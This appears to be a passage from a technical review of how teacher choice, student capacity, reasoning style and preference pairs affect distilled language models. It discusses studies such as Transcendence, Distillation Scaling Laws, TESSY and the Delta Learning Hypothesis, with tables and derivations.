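With the same prompts, the choice of teacher changed the AlpacaEval score by a factor of three but made little difference to knowledge. Bigger teachers weren't reliably better. Command R+, with 104 billion parameters, had the lowest AlpacaEval score. Differences between teachers could therefore be an alternative explanation for the puzzle results.

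A teacher's own score was also a poor predictor of its student's score. Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B were essentially tied on AlpacaEval, but their students scored 41% and 25%. Feuer and Hegde think that students learn a teacher's thoroughness, clarity and tone more easily than its accuracy, and that the judge gives higher scores for these qualities. The students did copy formatting closely, using headings, lists and bold text about as often as their own teachers, and one student used them about 2.6 times as often as the other.

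Mixing two teachers gave no overall benefit. With 500,000 conversations, the average over nine benchmarks was 0.37 for Qwen2.5 72B alone, 0.36 for Llama 3.3 70B alone and 0.36 for an equal mixture. On AlpacaEval, the mixture kept most of the better teacher's advantage, scoring 39.9% compared with 41.7% for Qwen and 27.4% for Llama. Mixing is therefore useful mainly when a developer doesn't know which teacher is better, because it loses little compared with using the better one alone.

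A mixture of teachers would also be less useful if their answers were alike. Feuer and Hegde measured the word overlap between different models' answers to the same prompt using ROUGE-1, which is 0 when two texts share no words and 1 when they use the same words. The averages ranged from 0.19 to 0.37. They call this unusually similar and suggest that people's answers would vary more, but they didn't collect any from people to compare. Word overlap is also a crude measure of whether two answers would teach a student the same thing. Answers from Qwen and Llama had similar overlap scores, but students trained on them got very different AlpacaEval scores.

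### How a student can outplay its sources

Variety can also help without any reinforcement learning. In *Transcendence*, Zhang and colleagues trained chess models on weak players' games, and the models outplayed those players at low temperature. The training data included no player ratings, and nothing in the training rewarded good moves.

The mechanism resembles a majority vote. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move and 15% choose each of four bad moves. A model that copies the players exactly finds the best move 40% of the time. Sampling at temperature $\tau$ raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. The best move's probability becomes 64% at $\tau = 0.5$ and 93% at $\tau = 0.25$, and it approaches 100% as $\tau$ approaches zero.

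The vote works only if the players make different mistakes, because low temperature also amplifies any mistake that is more common than the best move.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a student can surpass even a single player who usually makes the best move and otherwise moves at random, and that it can also surpass specialists who know different things. For example, five experts might each be perfect on a different fifth of all positions and choose at random among 20 possible moves on the rest. Each expert would find the best move 24% of the time overall. In every position, the mixture of all five would give the best move a probability of 24% and every other move 4%, so a student at low temperature would always play correctly. But if the four non-specialists all made the same wrong move, that move would have a probability of 80% and the student would copy it.

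In the experiments, low temperature helped most in a small number of positions. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to nearly zero raised a chess engine's estimate of the chance of winning after each move from 37.8% to 40.0% on average, with gains of over five points in some positions. The share of moves that matched the engine's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%.

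Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them because 1500 players share gaps in their understanding, whereas a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random slips. As evidence, they found that moves varied less in the datasets with stronger players. But their measure doesn't distinguish mistakes from other differences in moves, and it leaves out most of the middle game, where positions rarely recur.

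The student's limits could be part of the reason. The models had only 50 million parameters, and their input was a written list of moves rather than the board position. The two that surpassed the players they learned from both stopped at a rating of about 1500, as one would expect if models this small can't play much better than that. Training a larger model on the same games would help separate the two explanations.

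*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) describes two ways a model can surpass its sources besides removing their errors. It can choose the right specialist for each question, or combine knowledge that different experts hold. The first requires experts to answer mostly within their own field, and the second requires data with varied phrasing and enough examples of combined knowledge. The experiments used controlled settings, and the framework doesn't cover discovering skills that no source has. Zhang and colleagues likewise present the chess result as evidence of fewer errors, not new reasoning.

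Language models that learned from much the same web text probably share many misconceptions, so a vote among them should correct fewer errors than a vote among chess players. The puzzle students benefited from variety differently. Sampling at low temperature uses varied data by discarding the less common answers, while reinforcement learning depends on the student continuing to produce different answers so that it can find the ones that work.

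### More data of the same kind

Before these studies, the main evidence on the limits of imitation came from *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the answers from the best students as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But adding more conversations didn't improve the students' scores on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, and sometimes lowered them.

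The students learned ChatGPT's style much faster than its knowledge. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also gave a list 13% of the time. This rose to 50% after training on 20 million tokens and 81% after 150 million, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT.

More targeted data worked better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test based on Wikipedia.

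| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Questions like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so the targeted questions closed about a third of the smaller model's gap with ChatGPT and nearly two thirds of the larger one's. The broad conversations left both students further below their teacher than they had started, which a ceiling set by the teacher's quality can't explain.

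The broad prompts were varied. The most similar pairs had an average word overlap of only 8%, compared with 61% in an older instruction dataset. The students lacked examples relevant to the test, which is a problem of prompt coverage rather than general variety. Format may also explain part of the difference. The test gives credit only for an exact match, so a correct but conversational answer can lose points, and the targeted examples taught students to answer in a few words.

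Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers would gain more from better base models than from further imitation. Feuer and Hegde later supported part of this, finding that students pick up style from general chat data but gain knowledge and mathematical skill only from data made for that purpose. However, average scores kept rising for three of their four teachers as the data grew from 100,000 to 500,000 conversations. Gains tapered off early with the original dataset, which came mostly from GPT-3.5, so the teacher may partly explain the 2023 plateau.

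The puzzle experiments weaken the conclusion further. SFT on puzzles changed how well students later did in mathematics, which the puzzles didn't teach directly, and the size of the gain depended on who wrote the solutions. These solutions contained long chains of reasoning, which most ChatGPT conversations in 2023 did not. In the telecommunications study, SFT on final answers alone gave 42.2% on TeleMath, while adding one teacher's reasoning gave 72.0%. After reinforcement learning, the student trained on several teachers averaged 82.1% on seven telecommunications benchmarks, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 75.6% and GPT-5 at 71.9%. This student had 67,427 examples, all chosen for telecommunications.

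## Small students and teachers that are too strong for them

Better data help a student only if it can learn from them. Two problems can leave a small student well below a strong teacher. The student may lack the capacity to do what the teacher does, in which case a better student is needed. Or it may have the capacity, but the teacher's answers suit it so badly that imitating them does little good or even harm, and it needs different answers.

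### A ranking that reverses between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained four sizes of Qwen2.5 Instruct, a model family already trained to follow instructions, on the GSM8K mathematics problems. The SFT answers were the dataset's own worked solutions, not a teacher model's. The preference pairs came from a model's attempts at the same 7,473 training problems. The table shows accuracy on the test problems.

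| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |

SFT beat every offline preference method at 1.5B parameters but came last at 7B. SimPO, the worst of the preference methods at the smaller sizes, came first at 7B.

The 3B scores are so low mainly because of format. The table uses strict scoring, which accepts an answer only in the expected form. Flexible scoring also looks for the number elsewhere in the output, and it raises the untrained 3B model's score from 10.7% to 62.9%. Under flexible scoring, the trained versions all do worse than the untrained model, with 44.3% after SFT, 42.9% after DPO and 40.6% after SimPO. SFT's gain of 8 points under strict scoring is therefore a loss of 19 points under flexible scoring.

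Li points out that format also accounts for part of the reversal at 7B. Under flexible scoring, SFT gets 80.3%, DPO 85.0% and SimPO 81.0%, so DPO's lead over SFT shrinks from 7.4 points to 4.7 and SimPO's almost disappears. At 1.5B, SFT stays ahead of DPO under either kind of scoring.

It's less clear that size is the cause. The 7B students trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA), while the smaller ones trained all their weights. Li tried both approaches at 3B, found little difference and concluded that LoRA wasn't responsible. But the strict scores at 3B mostly measure format, so this is weak evidence about 7B. The 7B runs also took about 330 minutes, compared with 12 at 3B. That is far more than a model a little over twice the size should need, so the 7B students may have had more training. A software bug also made repeated runs identical, so each 7B score is effectively from a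 single run. With the bug fixed, two DPO runs at 3B differed by 4 points.

If size does matter, one likely reason is that a better student learns less from the same worked solutions. A model that solves 31% of the problems can learn a lot from correct solutions, while one that solves 76% may already write better explanations than the short ones in the dataset. If each student also supplied its own preference pairs, the pairs would have improved with size while the SFT answers stayed the same. Learning from feedback would then overtake imitation, as in the bandit example.

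But the problem at 1.5B may be DPO's loss rather than poor pairs. Li trained 20 variants of DPO at that size, with five runs each, and none was significantly better than the original after correcting for multiple comparisons. ORPO, whose loss includes SFT, scored highest at 53.9%, almost level with SFT on the worked solutions. Raghavendra and colleagues had earlier found that DPO did little for small base models. Li's students weren't base models, but they may still have needed direct training on the expected format.

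The choice of method made little difference outside the training task. On the harder MATH benchmark, the five methods Li compared at 1.5B parameters scored within 0.6 points of each other.

Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, tested a much smaller model, the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. One task was to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. SFT reached 89.9% accuracy, DPO alone 89.5%, and SFT followed by DPO 90.1%, with one run each.

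The task itself explains why the results are so close. There are only two possible answers, and each preference pair consists of the right one and the wrong one. Let $z$ be the log-odds that the model assigns to the right answer. The version of DPO in the paper leaves out the reference model, so the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \sigma(z), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta z).$$

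These functions differ only in the scaling factor $\beta$, so they should give similar results with a model of any size. Increasing the training data from 2,830 to 283,000 examples made far more difference, raising accuracy from 78.7% to 88.7%.

The other task was to continue Shakespeare's sonnets, with the original lines as the chosen answers and GPT-2's own attempts as the rejected ones. DPO raised overlap with the original lines by at most 0.28 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as scores varied between random seeds. Feng and Yang suggest that preference training needs a larger model and more data to be useful. But the experiment used only 65 to 325 pairs, so the small gain could be due to the small model, the small dataset or both.

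### The strongest teacher with the weakest student

CL-bench tests whether a model can learn from a long document, such as a technical standard or the rules of a game, and apply what it learned to a task. An answer counts only if it meets every item on a checklist. *Learning to Learn from Context* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) built 9,625 training examples of this kind from public documents, changing names and numbers so that models couldn't rely on memory. Three teachers answered the same prompts, and a separate copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B trained on each teacher's answers. Before training, the model scored 13.7%.

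| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student's score | Teacher's reasoning (median tokens) | Student's reasoning (median tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 20.9% | 19.8% | 2,821 | 2,936 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 23.9% | 22.8% | 7,850 | 7,626 |
| Kimi-K3 | 27.0% | 19.7% | 3,764 | 4,109 |

The students of GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8 each scored 1.1 points below their teachers, and Kimi-K3's student scored 7.3 points below. With 1,899 test tasks, each score has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the students of Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.2 are tied, and the lead of Qwen3.8's student is probably real.

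Wu and colleagues think reasoning length is an important part of the explanation. Each student reasoned for about as long as its teacher. Kimi-K3 does better than Qwen3.8 with half as many tokens, but Kimi-K3's student learned to be brief without learning to do as much with each token.

In one task, the model plays a grumpy neighbour helping someone install a doorbell. Its instructions say to refuse personal questions gruffly and return to the job. The user has lost a screw and asks whether the neighbour has one at home. Kimi-K3's student wrote 155 tokens of reasoning, suggested looking for the spare in the box and missed the rule about personal questions. Qwen3.8's student wrote 408 tokens of reasoning, went through the rules one by one, identified the question as possibly personal and passed the task. Both teachers also passed.

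A later experiment supports this explanation. Wu and colleagues continued training Qwen3.8's student with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for the share of checklist items it met. It scored 24.6% with a median of 10,481 tokens of reasoning. When they also penalized long reasoning, the score fell to 20.9% and the median to 4,012 tokens, both close to the figures for Kimi-K3's student.

But length can't be the full explanation. Kimi-K3's student reasoned for 40% longer than GLM-5.2's and did no better, and another version of the reward led to 14,398 tokens of reasoning but a score of only 22.8%. Qwen3.8 also comes from the same model family as the student, which may have made its answers easier to learn from regardless of length.

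Reinforcement learning also raised the student of GLM-5.2 from 19.8% to 24.5%, almost the same as the student of Qwen3.8 and well above GLM-5.2 itself. A lack of capacity therefore can't explain the student's lower score after SFT on GLM-5.2's answers. Wu and colleagues don't report a reinforcement learning run for the student of Kimi-K3, but capacity probably doesn't explain its score either, since it is the same model. The choice of teacher still mattered on a related benchmark of everyday situations, where the two students trained with reinforcement learning scored 9.1% and 13.8%.

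### How a better teacher can make a worse student

Researchers speak of a *capacity gap* when a stronger teacher produces a worse student. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied it by training hundreds of millions to billions of parameters at a time, with models from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters as teachers and students. Their students learned during pre-training by matching the teacher's full probabilities for each next token. They measured each model's loss on real text, where lower is better, and fitted this formula for the student's loss $L_S$:

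$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1 + \left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde{L}_S\, d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Here $L_T$ is the teacher's loss, $N_S$ is the student's number of parameters, and $D_S$ is the number of tokens it trains on. $\tilde{L}_S$ is the loss the student would reach on the same number of tokens without a teacher. The other symbols are positive constants fitted to the data (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in DPO).

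The first term, $L_T$, is the teacher's loss, and the rest measures how far the student falls short of copying the teacher. As the teacher improves, $L_T$ goes down but the shortfall goes up, because a better teacher is harder to copy. The student gets worse once the shortfall grows faster than $L_T$ falls. A larger student, or one with more training data, has a smaller shortfall and can benefit from a better teacher before it starts to get worse.

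A simplified version with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose the shortfall is $k/L_T^3$, with $k = 4$ for a large student and $k = 8$ for a small one, and that the teacher's loss improves from 2.4 to 2.0. The large student's loss falls from 2.69 to 2.50, while the small student's rises from 2.98 to 3.00.

In the fitted formula, the teacher's size and training data matter only through their effect on its loss, so a small teacher trained on a lot of data can be too strong for a student, just as a large one can. Busbridge and colleagues therefore describe the capacity gap as a difference in what the two models can represent and learn, and size is only one part of that difference.

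They also prove that the effect can occur in a simple mathematical model. Suppose the task has 16 equally important parts, each with a correct weight of 1, and a model's squared weights can add up to at most 4. A teacher that can represent only the first four parts gives each a weight of 1, for a total squared error of 12. A teacher that can represent all 16 gives each a weight of 0.5, which lowers the error to 4. A student that can represent only the first four parts has an error of 12 if it copies the first teacher and 13 if it copies the second. It does worse with the second because that teacher is less accurate on the four parts the student can learn, in exchange for accuracy on the other 12.

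The student in this example would have done better to learn directly from the correct weights. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026), a study of pre-training, students learned from both the teacher's probabilities and the real next token, and the best mix of the two varied with the teacher. For a student with 1.7 billion parameters and teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, average benchmark accuracy rose by 4.3% with a teacher of the student's own size, 3.5% with a 3.8-billion-parameter teacher and 2.8% with an 8-billion-parameter one. An earlier checkpoint of the largest teacher, trained on 30 billion tokens, also gave a gain of 4.3%.

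These are relative gains on a score of about 40%, so the best and worst differ by only about 0.6 percentage points. The student still scored higher with each of these strong teachers than with no teacher.

Lu and Liu also found that a teacher's loss predicted the student's gain well on text like the training data, as the scaling law would suggest. But on other kinds of text, smaller teachers with a higher loss often helped more than larger ones with a lower loss.

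Both studies concern pre-training on a teacher's probabilities, while the CL-bench students learned from finished answers. Busbridge and colleagues expect their broader findings to carry over but haven't tested this. The capacity gap also can't explain why a teacher's answers would leave a student worse than it was before training.

### Letting the student choose its own words

In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on programming solutions written by GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI. Qwen3-8B had already learned to reason at length before answering. After the fine-tuning, its scores fell on all four programming benchmarks.

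They suspected that the two models' different styles were the cause. A reasoning model's text mixes steps that solve the problem with phrases such as "wait" or "okay, let's see", which differ from model to model. Learning new phrases uses up training without making the student better at programming, and may disturb what it already knows.

The TESSY method has the student and teacher write each solution together. The student starts with up to 20 tokens, and a small classifier cuts the text off where it shifts from style to problem-solving. The teacher continues from there until a second classifier detects a return to style, and the two models keep taking turns until the reasoning is complete. The student then writes the final answer. The teacher writes about 78% of the tokens.

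| Training data for Qwen3-8B | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 | LiveCodeBench Pro | OJBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 49.6% | 25.4% | 18.8% |
| Teacher's solutions | 41.3% | 36.6% | 22.1% | 8.7% |
| TESSY | 62.9% | 55.4% | 36.7% | 25.4% |

Including some of the student's own text wasn't enough. Training on an equal mixture of complete solutions from the teacher and the student gave a score of 11.9% on OJBench, and training on solutions with the teacher's reasoning and the student's final answer gave 12.5%.

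The choice of teacher also matters, as the style explanation predicts. TESSY's advantage over the teacher's own solutions was about 17 points with GPT-OSS-120B, 3.5 with DeepSeek-R1 and 1.1 with a larger Qwen3 model, whose style is presumably closest to the student's.

A lack of capacity doesn't explain the damage. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base, which has the same number of parameters as Qwen3-8B, on the same GPT-OSS solutions, and it improved. The base model had fewer skills to lose. It still performed much worse than the original Qwen3-8B, so starting again from a base model would not have been a good remedy.

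However, TESSY changes more than style. When Huang and colleagues scored the training solutions on OJBench with a 40,000-token limit, TESSY's solutions scored 11 points higher than GPT-OSS's. GPT-OSS caught up only with a limit of 64,000. The student's phrases seem to have made the teacher finish its reasoning sooner. The trained students also had a 40,000-token limit, so those that copied GPT-OSS may have run out of room more often. If so, their problem was partly the reverse of the Kimi-K3 problem, because they learned to reason for too long instead of too briefly.

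Another result suggests that style is not the only cause. In one condition, the student saw the teacher's answer and wrote reasoning in its own words to reach it. Training on this reasoning still lowered the OJBench score to 14.2%. A model that already knows the answer can skip the work of finding it, so the reasoning may have been poor practice for solving new problems.

*TraceForge* (2026) better shows how much style matters when the answers stay the same. Replacing the teacher's own reasoning with reasoning in the style of the student's model family added 3.7 points on one programming benchmark and 7.1 on another. The paper also reports a difference of more than 50 points between two ways of writing reasoning for the same answers, but the worse version scored only 4% and 7%, which looks more like a breakdown than a mismatch of style.

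### Too small, or badly matched

One way to tell the two problems apart is to train several students on the same teachers' answers. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 11 teachers solve the same 5,000 mathematics problems and trained five base models on each set of solutions. The table shows average scores on four mathematics benchmarks for some of the combinations.

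| Teacher | Teacher's score | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 91.1 | 29.6 | 47.3 | 28.1 | 77.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 22.9 | 40.7 | 15.2 | 66.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 33.0 | 52.0 | 27.1 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.5 | 34.2 | 52.0 | 26.5 | 74.6 |

If a student is too small for its teacher, a larger student should benefit from the same answers. The results for DeepSeek-R1 partly fit this. Using it as the teacher instead of Qwen3-8B lowered the scores of the two Qwen2.5 students by almost 5 points but raised the 14B student's score by 2.5. Llama, a weak student, also did slightly better with DeepSeek-R1, so size and ability don't explain everything.

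GPT-OSS-120B is better at mathematics than Qwen3-8B, but it was a worse teacher for all five students, by 8 to 13 points. Even the 14B student couldn't make good use of its solutions, so the problem looks more like a poor match between teacher and student than a lack of capacity in the student. Training on GPT-OSS-120B's answers also badly hurt performance in the TESSY experiment.

The two problems can also occur together. Qwen2.5 3B scored 11 points higher with Qwen3-8B as its teacher than with GPT-OSS-120B, and the 7B model scored another 18 points higher with the same teacher. Even with the best of the 11 teachers, the 3B student scored 48 points below that teacher. But parameter count alone is a poor guide to what a student can learn. Llama 3.1 8B scored below Qwen2.5 3B with every teacher, while Qwen3 4B scored up to 61.9, nearly twice as much as Qwen2.5 3B. Better pre-training can evidently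 make up for a smaller size.

Choosing the answers that a student finds most likely would avoid a bad match, but it would also leave the student with little to learn. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) warns that this kind of selection throws away the teacher's most valuable steps, such as an unexpected way to break up a problem. Yang and colleagues instead look for tokens that the student is unlikely to write but ranks highly among its options. For a whole solution, they compute

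$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_k \text{rank}_k}{\sum_k -\log p_k},$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the student gives to token $k$, and $\text{rank}_k$ is 1 for the student's most likely token, 2 for the next and so on. Lower is better. A token with a probability of 5% that ranks second contributes 2 to the top and 3.0 to the bottom, a ratio of 0.67. The ratio is 9.5 for a token that the student already expects with 90% probability, and 7.2 for one with a probability of 0.1% that ranks 50th. So the measure favours answers that are new to the student but within reach. Across the 11 teachers, its average rank correlation with the students' final scores was 0.86 in strength.

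*Beyond Imitation* (2026) tests the match more directly by giving a student the first part of a correct solution and measuring how often it can finish it. If the student regularly fails from a point where the teacher succeeds, the solution may be correct but of little use to that student. A developer could run this test before training, then try a different teacher or break the same solution into smaller steps. If the student fails with every version, probably only a more capable student will help. In the extreme case, no setting of the student's parameters can reproduce what the teacher does.

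## Preference pairs from models no stronger than the student

Most of the teachers discussed so far were stronger than their students. A student that imitates a weaker teacher usually gets worse, but Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that preference training on the same weak answers can make the student better. Their experiment is the most direct test of whether the quality of the training answers limits how good the student can become.

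Let $\mu(x,y)$ be the quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The hypothesis is that there are natural preference pairs, with $\mu(x,y_w) > \mu(x,y_l)$, that meet two conditions:

1. The chosen answer is no better than what the student can already write, so SFT on it does harm or at best doesn't help.
2. Preference training on the pair still lifts the student above $\mu(x,y_w)$.

The *quality delta* is the difference in quality between the two answers in a pair. The hypothesis is only that such pairs exist, so the more useful questions are how common they are and how much a student can gain from them.

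### Three tests with weak answers

The first test used UltraFeedback, the preference dataset behind Zephyr. Geng and colleagues removed every answer written by a model rated near or above Llama 3.2 3B on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers. They then trained two Llama models that had already been post-trained. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks.

| Training | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
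|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO on the pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 |

For the 8B model, the two methods ended 8.4 points apart although they used the same chosen answers. DPO gained only 0.6 points, and more than half of that came from one benchmark, IFEval. The answers in UltraFeedback were weak, but they had been rated by a strong model, GPT-4.

The second test replaced quality with an easily counted feature, the number of bold section headers in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 5.9 headers per answer before training.

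| Training | Headers per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 9 | 24.6 |
| SFT on answers with 3 | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on answers with three headers lowered the header count, while DPO on pairs that preferred three headers to two raised it almost fourteenfold. In the controls, shown in the last two rows, reversing the labels lowered the count and using pairs with no difference in headers left it about the same, so the increase came from the difference in headers and not from DPO in general.

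The student that reached 81.1 had started to turn nearly every word into a new header, which scores very well by this definition of quality but would be useless to a reader. It had learned from the pairs that more headers are better, but no pair included an answer with too many. If a student learns that one more header is worth a reward of $g$, the optimum for preference training multiplies the probability of an answer with $k$ headers by $e^{gk/\beta}$. This factor keeps growing as $k$ rises past the three headers in the training answers. A real preference dataset can contain many such one-sided differences, for example in length or confidence.

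In the third test, the student, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the chosen answers to 50,000 prompts, and the smaller Llama 3.2 3B wrote the rejected ones, so the student never saw a chosen answer better than its own. DPO raised the student's average from 63.9 to 64.3, with gains on seven of the eight benchmarks. SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. A gain of 0.4 points is weak evidence alone, but reversing the labels moved the score in the opposite direction, as the hypothesis predicts.

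### Replacing GPT-4o with a rule about size

Tülu 3 is an open recipe for post-training Llama 3.1 8B. In its preference stage, models with up to 72 billion parameters answer about 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o scores the answers at a cost of around $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the student, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but removed all the strong models and did not have the answers judged. One small model wrote every chosen answer, and the next smaller model in its family wrote every rejected one. The scores below are averages over 11 benchmarks.

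| Preference pairs | Chosen model's score | Rejected model's score | Student's score after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | – | – | 63.0 |

The best small-model pairs beat the original data by 0.4 points, but most of that lead comes from AlpacaEval 2, so the two are best regarded as tied. AlpacaEval 2 also accounts for about a third of the gain over the untrained student, though the average of the other ten benchmarks still rose by more than 4 points.

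Qwen2.5 3B, which wrote the chosen answers, had about the same average score as the student but scored much higher on MATH, at 63.1% compared with 31.2%. DPO raised the student's MATH score to 42.6%, which is still well below Qwen's, so this part of the gain doesn't show the student exceeding the model it learned from.

The other pairs give cleaner evidence. On GSM8K, Llama 3.2 3B scored 75.7% and the student 76.0%, and training on the Llama pairs raised the student to 81.5%. Qwen2.5 1.5B scored below the student on nine of the 11 benchmarks, yet its pairs improved the student on eight of those nine. A student can therefore exceed both its own earlier scores and those of the model that wrote its chosen answers, although the gains were smaller when that model was as weak as Qwen2.5 1.5B.

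A gap between teacher and critic doesn't easily explain these results, because the only critic was a rule that the larger model's answer is better. GPT-4o agreed with the rule on 80.5% of the same pairs, and the student trained on GPT-4o's labels scored 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 it reached with the rule. The rule also worked on another student, OLMo 2 7B, which scored 55.0 with the rule and 54.8 with its original preference data.

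Strong models may still have contributed indirectly, even though the recipe doesn't use them to make the pairs. The small Qwen and Llama models had already been through their developers' post-training, which may have relied on stronger models. The difference between them reflects whatever the larger one learned better from that training.

### How large the difference should be

Geng and colleagues then built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored 10,000 answers from each model on a scale from 1 to 5, which gave an average quality delta for each pairing. The student's score rose with the delta up to about 0.55 and then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 pairs fell on the same curve. The Tülu 3 and Qwen2.5 3B pairs both had deltas above 0.55, which may be why they worked equally well even though GPT-4o rated their chosen answers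 quite differently (4.44 and 3.98).

Two pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the student worse than it was before training. The student became less likely to give either answer in a pair, which the DPO loss allows. Geng and colleagues suspect that this does most harm when both answers are much better than the student's own, since the student then learns to avoid good answers. A small delta also makes the size rule less reliable, because the larger model's answer is often no better than the smaller model's.

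The quality of the chosen answers mattered less for DPO than answer quality did for SFT. In a separate comparison, SFT helped only when the teacher was stronger than the student, and its gains grew steadily with the teacher's strength. DPO helped whichever model wrote the chosen answers, and its gains changed little once that model was about as good as the student. DPO with chosen answers from Qwen2.5 3B beat SFT on answers from the 72B model.

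That last comparison favours DPO in two ways. For each chosen model, Geng and colleagues reported DPO's best result among the possible rejected models, whereas SFT uses no rejected answers and so had no such selection. More importantly, Tülu-3-8B-SFT had already been fine-tuned on answers written by people and GPT-4o, as they acknowledge, so it had less left to learn from further SFT. Because the experiment compares two ways of continuing training after thorough imitation, it doesn't conflict with the finding that SFT on GPT-4's answers was enough for base models.

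The student exceeded the answers in its preference data, but it had earlier seen answers from much stronger sources. Preference training may have brought out abilities that the student already had from SFT or pre-training, which limits what we can conclude from the experiment about the data ceiling.

### Why two weak teachers can point towards the truth

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, where each model is a direction in $d$-dimensional space. Each input $x$ is drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, with the same spread in every direction. Its true label is 1 if it lies on the positive side of the plane through the origin perpendicular to the true direction $\theta^*$, and 0 otherwise. A model with direction $\theta$ assigns labels in the same way, using the plane perpendicular to $\theta$. It mislabels only the points between the two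 planes, so its error rate is the angle between $\theta$ and $\theta^*$ divided by 180°.

Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles that the student, the chosen teacher and the rejected teacher make with $\theta^*$. A higher cosine means a more accurate model. The teachers label each point $y_c$ and $y_r$, and the student minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[\log p_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big], \qquad \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -(y_c - y_r)\,x.$$

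Where the teachers agree, the gradient is zero. Where they disagree, the student moves towards the chosen teacher's label. Averaged over all points, the student moves in the direction

$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}.$$

The component of $v$ along $\theta^*$ is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive whenever the chosen teacher is more accurate than the rejected one, however bad both are. Imitating the chosen teacher would instead pull the student towards $\theta_c$, including all its errors.

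But $v$ also has a part perpendicular to $\theta^*$, which comes from the teachers' errors. Training improves the student at first if

$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 \langle e_0, e_v \rangle > 0,$$

where $e_0$ and $e_v$ are the parts of the student's direction (scaled to length 1) and of $v$ that are perpendicular to $\theta^*$. The first term is the useful signal. The second is noise, and it does harm when the teachers' errors reinforce the errors the student already makes. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so this term is usually small.

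For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, the cosines are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, and the first term is 0.096. In 2,000 dimensions, the second term is typically only about 0.013, positive or negative. Geng and colleagues calculate that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with these accuracies would improve the student.

The theorem guarantees an improvement but not a large one. In this example, if all three models' errors are exactly perpendicular to each other, the student's accuracy peaks at 80.2%. With further training it falls towards 57%, below both teachers, because the student's direction approaches $v$ and most of $v$ is noise. The gain is much larger if the teachers make the same kind of mistakes, since these mostly cancel when one teacher's direction is subtracted from the other's. If the teachers' errors lie in the same direction and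 are still perpendicular to the student's, accuracy can reach 87%.

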